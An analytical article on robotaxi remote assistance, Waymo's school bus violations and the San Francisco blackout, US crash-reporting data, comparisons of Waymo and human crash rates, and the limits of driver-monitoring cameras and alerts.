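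In the simplest kind of remote help, the car sends a worker its camera images and a question, such as whether the road ahead is closed. The worker picks an answer, and the software uses it in deciding what to do.

A worker can also suggest a path, for example around a lorry unloading in the lane. The software still steers and brakes, and it can stop if something gets in the way. Both kinds of help count as remote assistance. In remote driving, the worker steers, accelerates and brakes while watching live video.

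The companies defend remote assistance by arguing that the car stays in control. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its workers respond only to requests from the car, which can use or reject their advice. Waymo told a US senator that these exchanges "typically last only seconds" (The Verge) and that the software resolves most requests before a human responds (Particle News). A separate US team deals with crashes and emergency crews, and in rare cases can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph.

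This division of work is sensible because the car's sensors cover its surroundings without a network delay, while a person is better at working out why a construction worker is waving. It also means that a lost connection need not cause a crash, because the car can still brake and look for somewhere to stop.

### What delay does

A remote worker sees the road slightly late. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote operations, including how long information takes to travel between car and worker. His office published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

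| Company | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo, workers in the US | 150 ms |
| Waymo, workers abroad | 250 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to worker, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figures |

In remote driving, the image takes time to reach the worker, and the command takes time to travel back. If each trip takes 150 milliseconds, a car at 25 mph travels 3.4 metres during the two trips, plus another 11 metres if the worker takes a second to react. The Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

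The report says there is no comparable research on remote assistance, and it is less convincing when it treats the same delays as a danger there. A worker helping a stopped car determine whether a road is closed needs a few seconds to study the scene anyway, so another quarter of a second hardly matters. A longer wait can matter, because someone may step into the road in the meantime and the car then has to detect that person itself.

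To catch silent failures by having workers watch every car all the time, a company would need roughly one worker per moving car, and people are poor at monitoring something that rarely goes wrong. Even an attentive worker would often be too late. A car at 25 mph would travel about 34 metres before a remote worker could intervene, assuming the worker took the 2.7 seconds that drivers average in takeover experiments and the network added 0.3 seconds of delay. Continuous watching might still catch slower errors, such as driving through a long work zone.

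### Waymo and the school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on a hinged arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street facing the right side of a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down the other side past the stop sign.

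NHTSA opened the investigation *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) on 17 October. The agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had by then begun documenting violations and eventually counted 19. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Atlanta's public schools recorded six more.

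Waymo updated its software, but the Austin district reported five more incidents in November. The district asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had fixed the problem. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had complied with the district's request or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

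On 10 December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It said a software problem could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Waymo also said it had finished installing the fix on 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

The recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. This suggests that Waymo thought the fault was new. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that the fault is troubling whether it was old or new. If it was old, Waymo had failed to notice it or act on it. If it was new, the millions of miles driven safely with earlier software were a poor guide to how the new software would behave near school buses.

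Koopman also points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, somebody had to see a robotaxi make the mistake, so the counts depend heavily on where the cameras are.

### The worker who answered "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

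Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the worker, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not determined why the worker gave the wrong answer, and its account does not describe what the worker could see. The Senate report suggests that the worker may have lacked a US driving licence or had a slow connection, but neither explanation fits well. Waymo's exception to the US licence requirement applies to its overseas workers, and this worker was in Michigan. Waymo's usual delay from US centres is also far too short to matter here, though this connection may have been slower.

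The report's other objection is stronger. All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and this car followed it.

A car can reject advice only if its own evidence contradicts it, and a car usually asks because its evidence is unclear. Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus's signals are active at 60%, and workers answer such questions wrongly 1 time in 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

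(0.6 × 0.01) ÷ (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) = 0.006 ÷ 0.402 ≈ 1.5%

If the software had initially put the chance at 99%, a "No" would have lowered it to 50%, and the car should have stayed where it was. But at 99%, the software would not have needed to ask. Being able to reject advice protects the car well when a remote worker suggests a path through a parked car, but much less when the worker wrongly answers a question the software could not settle itself.

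Even a 1.5% chance of driving past children at a bus is hard to justify when the alternative is usually a short wait. The car could pass a possible school bus only after two workers agree, or it could wait until the bus leaves.

### Did the recall work?

The Austin incident happened eight weeks after Waymo finished installing its remedy, and the district reported another on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles.

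In its filing, NHTSA says that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the public version of the filing hides the total. It also reports Waymo's reply that the company has had no citations since March.

Most of the incidents came after the remedy, so it did not end the violations, but it could still have made them rarer. The faulty software was on the road for about three months before the remedy, and up to nine months of school have followed. If 20 incidents came before the remedy and 30 in the nine school months after it, the monthly rate would have halved, and the rate per car would have fallen further because Waymo's fleet was growing. Waymo's reply is also weak evidence, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police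 officer catches it.

Better stopping would not have prevented the violation on 12 January either, since the car did stop. To prevent it, the worker would have had to answer differently, or the car would have had to not rely on that answer.

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey-based figure of about 39.3 million violations a year, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were other passenger vehicles. Koopman estimates that Waymo's record was still perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and the published counts are too incomplete to confirm it.

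### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases the car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the junction for the answer.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. The times below come from a later Waymo filing (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission and the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

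| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the power cut, and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 | Requests to remote workers rise well above normal |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 | Firefighters are on their way to a fire when a Waymo blocks one of their units |
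| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives the most reports of trouble with robotaxis |

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first would not say how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Those stops total at least 53 hours. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96% of cases, and people had to retrieve the rest, which the city puts at up to 64.

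Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city acknowledges that it can't easily separate the harm done by stalled cars from that done by the power cut. But it identified 42 reported incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The count may be low because city staff had more urgent things to do than write reports.

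A staffing calculation shows how this can happen to a company with enough workers for a normal day. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars needs help once an hour, for 30 seconds. The average number of busy workers is

1,000 × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 8

If all 1,000 cars ask within five minutes, the company needs

1,000 × 30 seconds ÷ 300 seconds = 100

A company with 10 workers could answer 20 requests a minute. After five minutes it would have answered 100, and the other 900 would take another 45 minutes even if no car asked again. Each stalled car also holds up traffic, which may lead other cars to ask for help.

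Waymo told SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at a hearing in March that the surge also slowed the telephone line emergency crews use to reach the company. City dispatchers called the line 31 times that evening, for a total of more than two and a half hours. One worker spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

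A smaller version of the problem had occurred in the city in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That seems right, although the company's staffing was so critical because the software tends to request confirmation.

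Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights that have lost power, and a way to tell its cars that a whole area is without power, so that they send fewer requests. This should help in the next power cut, but less in an earthquake or a large fire, which could prompt thousands of different requests. Remote workers also can't respond to a car that has no connection, and Axios reported that the power cut affected mobile phone networks.

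Helping each car separately may not be enough either. Some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Someone then has to work out which car should move first.

### What the companies would not disclose

None of the seven companies told Markey how often their cars need remote help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, and Tesla left the question out of its reply, according to *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*.

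Waymo did disclose that about 70 workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for its fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that they work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Half of the workers are overseas, and Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use overseas workers.

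Seventy workers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the workers spent all of that time helping the cars, they would average less than 1 minute 46 seconds per ride. The cars must therefore do nearly all of the driving without help, as Waymo says. But that is still enough time for several short questions on every ride, and the figures don't show how many rides would have ended in a blocked lane without an answer.

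A simple count would need careful definition, as an older dispute shows. In the letter that opened the inquiry, Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements for all of 2020. The two figures may count different things, and nobody has publicly explained the gap.

The ratio of workers to cars will matter more as fleets grow. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, which would require about 470 workers on duty at the February ratio. If better software reduces routine requests, the company could manage with fewer workers, but it would then have fewer available to respond if an unusual event caused many cars to send requests at once.

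### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla's remote workers can drive the car themselves. The company told Markey that they take over only as a last resort, once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and that they can then drive it at up to 10 mph, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*.

*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) identifies five collisions under remote driving in the crash reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA by October 2026. In Austin in July 2025, a remote worker took over a car that would not move forward, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remotely driven car hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor aboard but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

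The first crash for which Tesla formally listed a remote driver happened in Houston in May 2026, when a car hit a tree stump (Electrek, 2026). Two more followed in August. One car touched a parked SUV in Dallas at 0.4 mph while squeezing past a concrete mixer, and another hit a dumpster in an Austin alley at about 1 mph.

Every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, as Lambert writes, but the data come from crash reports, which don't include takeovers that went well. Tesla has not said how many takeovers there were in total, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. Remote workers also take over in places the software couldn't handle, which are probably harder to drive in than average.

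Network delay may have contributed to the faster crashes. At 9 mph, a car travels 1.2 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. The Dallas car, at 0.4 mph, would have moved only about 5 centimetres in that time, so the worker more likely misjudged the gap, which is easy to do on a screen.

The speed limit kept the damage small. Without remote driving, the car often has to stay where it is until somebody arrives, as happened with the Waymos that people had to retrieve in San Francisco. A Cybercab has no steering wheel for that person to use, so a remote driver may be the quickest way to clear the road.

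## How often do these failures lead to crashes?

Researchers need to know how far the cars drove to calculate a crash rate, and most companies don't publish that, though Waymo does. Counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, Waymo's driverless cars had about 1.3 per million miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with about 4.1 for human drivers in the same cities. Nobody outside the manufacturers can calculate a reliable rate for Level 2 cars, which are far more common. The best available comparison found no sign that they crash less often than similar cars without the system.

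No crash database directly counts how often a car or its human backup fails to recover from a driving error. A crash report usually shows whether the automation was on, but often not whether it made an error or whether the driver had time to correct it. Crash data also omit incidents without a collision, such as a robotaxi delaying an ambulance.

### What companies have to report

Most US data come from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued in June 2021. It requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the data can include crashes that had nothing to do with the automation.

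NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the rules from 16 June 2025.

| | Crashes reportable before the change | Crashes reportable since |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | The same, except that a towed vehicle no longer counts |
| Levels 3 to 5 | All of the above, plus almost any physical contact | Everything on the old Level 2 list, including a towed vehicle, plus damage likely to exceed $1,000 and some cheaper crashes |

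Totals from before and after June 2025 are therefore not comparable. Level 2 reports could fall simply because companies stopped reporting crashes in which a vehicle was towed but nothing more serious happened.

Report counts also overstate the number of crashes, because several companies could file reports on the same one. IIHS researchers found that 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024 described only 977 incidents. Towing data can also overstate the damage to driverless cars, because their operators send a truck whenever a car can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Damage alone would not explain this difference, since automated cars are usually the ones that get hit, often while stationary.

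NHTSA warns against treating crash totals as rates, because companies don't have to disclose how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. A company whose cars drive ten times as far as another's could report more crashes and still have the safer system.

### Why Tesla files most of the reports

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. Ford reported 35. Besides Tesla, only one manufacturer came close to 100, and nine reported fewer than 10 each. Yet more than half of the 2023 models from nine large manufacturers other than Tesla could steer themselves within a lane.

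Much of the gap comes from how companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data over the mobile network, and 83% of its reports came from this data. Ford's data programmes do not transmit whether an airbag has deployed, so Ford relies mainly on drivers to tell it about crashes. The NTSB concluded that crashes involving Level 2 systems are probably under-reported.

Better data transmission may not explain the whole gap. Without the reports that came from its cars' data, Tesla would still have about 415 reports, more than four times as many as any other manufacturer. Tesla owners may use the automation more, or their cars may crash more often while using it. The totals can't separate these explanations.

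Tesla's own count is incomplete too. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) says the company receives data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. A damaged antenna or a poor signal can keep Tesla from receiving data on even a severe crash.

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's monthly crash count rose from 135 in March 2026 to a record 236 in July. Four of the July crashes were fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports another three in November. The reporting rules did not change between March and July, so they can't explain the 75% rise, but more driving with the system on could. For the four fatal July crashes, Tesla had NHTSA withhold details that outsiders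 would need to work out what went wrong, namely the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was within its operational design domain.

### What NHTSA found in 956 Autopilot crashes

The most detailed federal evidence on failed recoveries is several years old. It comes from investigation EA22-002, in which NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 where Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after Tesla had recalled the system.

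NHTSA set aside 377 of the crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or was irrelevant, or the evidence was inconclusive. The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

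| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of the crashes, the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds. A car travelling at a motorway speed of 30 metres per second and braking at 7 m/s² must start braking at least 2.1 seconds before it would otherwise reach the obstacle. With 5 seconds of warning, that leaves the driver 2.9 seconds to start braking. Drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average. An attentive driver could usually have stopped or at least hit the obstacle more slowly, but a distracted one would have had little time to spare.

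NHTSA also examined how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78% the driver either didn't steer or steered that late.

These percentages show that lack of time was often not the main problem in these crashes. The data leave out errors that drivers corrected in time, so 82% is not the share of all Autopilot errors that drivers fail to respond to. NHTSA also had no comparison group of similar crashes without automation.

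Another 111 crashes probably involved mode confusion. The drivers appear to have turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering, perhaps without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the crash happened less than 5 seconds after the automatic steering switched off.

NHTSA does not appear to have published similar measurements for newer systems, though cars still hit stopped vehicles. In September 2026 the agency opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, over five such crashes. The crashes killed three people and injured 11, according to Lambert (2026), *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*.

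### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Cars with Level 2 systems nearly always have automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes. If emergency braking cuts crashes by 20% and the automatic steering has no effect, a Level 2 car will crash 20% less often than an old car with neither. To isolate the effect of partial automation, researchers have to compare cars that all have emergency braking.

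In a 2024 study that the NTSB summarises, Cicchino of IIHS compared the crash rates of Nissan Rogues (model years 2017–2019) and BMWs (2013–2017) that had Level 2 systems with those of the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking and lane-departure warnings. After adjusting for other differences, such as headlight quality, she found that the Level 2 cars did not have a lower crash rate. IIHS concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

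The study compared cars that had the system, whether or not it was on. This makes a real effect hard to detect. If drivers used the automation for 10% of their miles and it cut crashes by 20% while it was on, total crashes would fall by only 2%. An increase in crashes could be hard to detect for the same reason. The cars are also old, and none of them offered anything like Tesla's city driving. The result is good reason to doubt claims of a large safety benefit from early systems, but it provides little evidence about current ones.

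### Why few disengagements prove little

Before the federal order, outsiders often judged automated cars by their disengagements, the times when the automation failed or the driver had to take over for safety. California has for years required companies that test such cars with a driver on board to report their mileage and disengagements. Dividing the first by the second gives miles per disengagement, an apparent measure of skill.

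But the number of disengagements depends on the test driver as well as the software. If two cars each make 100 dangerous errors, and one driver catches 90 while the other catches 50, the second car will have far fewer disengagements even though its driver missed five times as many errors. In Tempe, the Uber operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, so a count of disengagements would have shown nothing wrong until then.

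A company can improve its disengagement figure by testing on easy roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. A cautious driver who takes over early makes the software look worse than it is. Once a company removes the driver, nobody is left in the car to disengage the system, even if remote workers often have to help.

Crash reports are better evidence because it is harder to exclude a collision by choosing a narrow definition. Jang describes an early analysis of California's reports in which Favarò and others found that, in most crashes between 2014 and 2017, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, usually when the automated car was stopped or nearly stopped.

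### Waymo's record against human drivers

The newest journal comparison, by Kusano and others in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), uses Waymo's own data and covers 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, and single-vehicle crashes that injured someone were also significantly rarer. Waymo has since raised its claim to 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

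A study from outside the company, by IIHS, is more persuasive. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) compares Waymo with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The comparison was difficult mainly because robotaxi companies report even tiny bumps, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and its company branding.

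After excluding incidents that were not on public roads, were not really crashes, or happened with the automation off, they had 736 crashes involving all companies. They judged 22% of them to be police-reportable. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64, in about 50 million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, as Collision Repair Mag reported. The rates are

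Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

human drivers: 900,509 ÷ 222,000 ≈ 4.06 crashes per million miles

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and the study itself break this down.

| | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
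| Austin | 4% higher |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

The Austin figure means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had two or three crashes over that distance at the four-city average.

The last row shows that Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often than human drivers on city streets, even though their cautious software may sometimes cause such crashes by braking for nothing.

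### How far to trust the Waymo result

Chance can't explain a difference this large. Waymo's count of 64 reportable crashes has a 95% range of roughly 48 to 80, which puts the reduction between 61% and 76%. Judgement about which crashes were reportable matters more, but it probably doesn't change the conclusion. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 as trivial. Jang used a language model to apply a written standard to the federal reports and rated 27% of comparable crashes as reportable, instead of 22%. If the extra crashes were spread evenly, Waymo's rate would rise to about 1.6 per million miles, still 61% below the human rate.

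The 81% reduction in injury crashes overstates how much better the cars drive, because driverless cars often have nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes Jang compared and 66% of the human ones. Among crashes of occupied driverless cars, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

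Waymo's cars also drove on a different mix of streets. About half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, according to 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology site. The study excluded motorways for both groups but could not match the individual streets or the time of day. Slower streets make crashes milder, but busy city centres may make them more frequent, so it is unclear which way this biases the total.

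*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with human drivers in recent cars with driver assistance, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer. This second comparison partly addresses some critics' objection that the human average includes people in old cars without modern safety features.

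The comparisons so far provide little evidence about deaths. The IIHS data contain no fatal crashes involving Level 4 cars in 50 million miles. That is unsurprising, because a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the US. By the same rule used for Fridman's Autopilot data, the true rate could still be as high as 3 deaths per 50 million miles, about five times the national average.

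The study is also limited to earlier software on ordinary streets. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, four times the distance IIHS examined, and the software that drove past school buses did not appear until August 2025. The study does not cover motorways, where California has since barred its driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues say that reading every report by hand won't be sustainable as fleets grow, so IIHS wants companies to report their mileage and NHTSA to collect better data.

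### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla also publishes crash rates for driving with Autopilot on and off. NHTSA notes that these are usually miles per airbag deployment or similar event, which leaves out most ordinary crashes. Only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment, so comparing Tesla's figure with a national rate for all police-reported crashes would make a car of average safety appear more than five times safer than it is.

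Comparing Tesla's own figures with each other avoids that problem but not the difference in roads. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, and that Autopilot has no effect on either. If drivers do 90% of their Autopilot miles on motorways, but only 30% of their manual miles, the expected rates are

Autopilot: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles

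by hand: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 crashes per million miles

Autopilot would appear to prevent 58% of crashes even if it prevented none. Drivers also tend to switch it off when the road gets difficult, so more of the dangerous miles count as manual driving.

Tesla's driverless cars would make a fairer comparison with Waymo's, but they had covered only about 380,000 miles by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. That is too little driving to show whether they crash at Waymo's rate or the human rate, because over that distance Waymo's rate would produce half a reportable crash on average and the human rate about one and a half.

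### Supervised cars against driverless ones

The evidence of safety is much stronger for driverless cars than for supervised ones, at least for Waymo on city streets. This doesn't mean that removing the human supervisor makes a car safer, because Waymo's cars also have more sensors than most private cars, stay within areas the company has chosen, and can ask remote workers for help. A Level 2 system without its driver would almost certainly crash far more often than it does now.

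Waymo could provide a more direct test, because it runs similar cars with and without a person at the wheel. Of its 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 25 involved cars that had someone supervising. But Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless cars, so outsiders can't compare the two crash rates.

IIHS describes Level 3 cars as very rare, and no study of their crash rate appears to exist. Nobody yet knows how often drivers respond in time to real takeover requests in their own cars on ordinary roads.

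## Do alerts, driver cameras and better displays help?

Alerts are good at getting drivers to respond, but it is less clear whether they make drivers watch the road between alerts. There is little evidence yet that they prevent crashes. Cameras can follow a driver's eyes, which steering sensors can't, but the camera system in Ford's Mustang Mach-E can mistake a driver looking at a phone for one looking at the road.

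### From a camera image to an alert

A driver monitoring system has to infer attention from something it can measure. The older method measures torque, the turning force the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. On the trip that ended in a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes. According to the NTSB, it detected torque from the driver for 25 seconds of that time.

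A torque sensor may not detect a driver who rests one hand on the wheel on a straight road, and it can mistake a weight hung on the wheel for a hand, even when the driver has both hands on a phone. Even an accurate reading doesn't show where the driver is looking. In the Volvo test-track experiment, requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference to how many crashed.

The Mach-E also has a camera on top of the steering column, facing the driver. Software uses the position of the head and eyes to work out which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen, and starts a timer when their gaze moves to any other zone.

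After the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds, the car shows a warning on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at that panel, the chime comes 3 seconds later. A driver who still doesn't look up gets a continuous sound and an alert they can feel. Finally, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

Ford designed this system to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. The car has a separate drowsiness detector, but it relies on irregular steering by the driver, so it can't work while the car steers itself.

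### What Ford's camera counted as attention

Ford's timer resets when the driver looks at the road for 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looks at the screen for 1.6 seconds and then at the road for 0.4 seconds is looking away 80% of the time, but the timer never gets past 1.6 seconds, so the car never gives an alert. The San Antonio driver's glances followed much the same pattern in the last 5 seconds.

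In the Philadelphia crash, the system recorded the driver as looking ahead while she was probably using a phone. NTSB investigators put a volunteer in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, first upright and then sideways. Each time, the system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". When he looked at markers just below the windscreen, it correctly classified his gaze as off the road.

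The system makes this mistake because it estimates which direction the driver is looking, and a phone at the top of the wheel is in almost the same direction as the road. The phone was also outside the view of the camera, which faces the driver from the steering column.

Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, has stricter criteria for its top ratings. The NTSB has summarised these criteria, so the 2022 Ford can be compared with them.

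| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detection after a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Can count as looking at the road | System must detect it |

Adding up the time spent looking away would catch the driver in the example, but only after 12.4 seconds, because each 2-second cycle adds 1.6 seconds to a total that must reach 10. At 30 metres per second, the car would travel 372 metres in that time. A driver who alternates 2.9 seconds on a phone with 2 seconds on the road would still stay within both limits while looking away 59% of the time, although 2 seconds is at least long enough to notice something.

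The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. An alert based on his total time looking away would probably have gone off before the crash, unless he reset the count by looking at the road for 2 seconds. The 3-second limit would have triggered his last alert at least 2 seconds earlier, or about 67 metres at his speed. But the car had already alerted him twice in those 30 seconds, and he looked away again both times. An earlier or additional alert would have given him another chance, but he might not have used it.

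The NTSB recommends that Ford count accumulated glances in its new cars and make the system distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. IIHS has tested for some of these weaknesses since 2024. Its testers check how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, have a driver hold a phone-sized object, and try to fool the check for hands on the wheel with a weight. Both IIHS and Consumer Reports rated Ford's BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems, so a good relative rating doesn't mean that a system will catch a distracted driver.

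### Do reminders make drivers more attentive?

The most detailed evidence comes from the IIHS study of 14 new Autopilot users. At the time, Autopilot checked attention only by measuring steering torque. The drivers set off 3,858 warnings, roughly one for every 3 miles with the system on. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

Alerts this frequent and this often wrong can cause alert fatigue, in which people dismiss alerts without considering what they mean. The study can't show what the drivers were thinking, but their behaviour is consistent with alert fatigue. They responded to the first reminder within about 3 seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated to a more urgent stage, and the rate of escalation fell by 64% between the first week and the fourth.

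While escalations fell over these weeks, other measures got worse. First reminders became more frequent. In the 10 seconds before and after each alert, drivers increasingly did things other than driving and took both hands off the wheel. They also let go of the wheel again sooner after the alert stopped.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concludes that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that designers need better safeguards to get drivers to pay attention as well. The data support her conclusion, but all 14 drivers received the reminders, so we can't tell how they would have behaved without them, and they might have paid even less attention.

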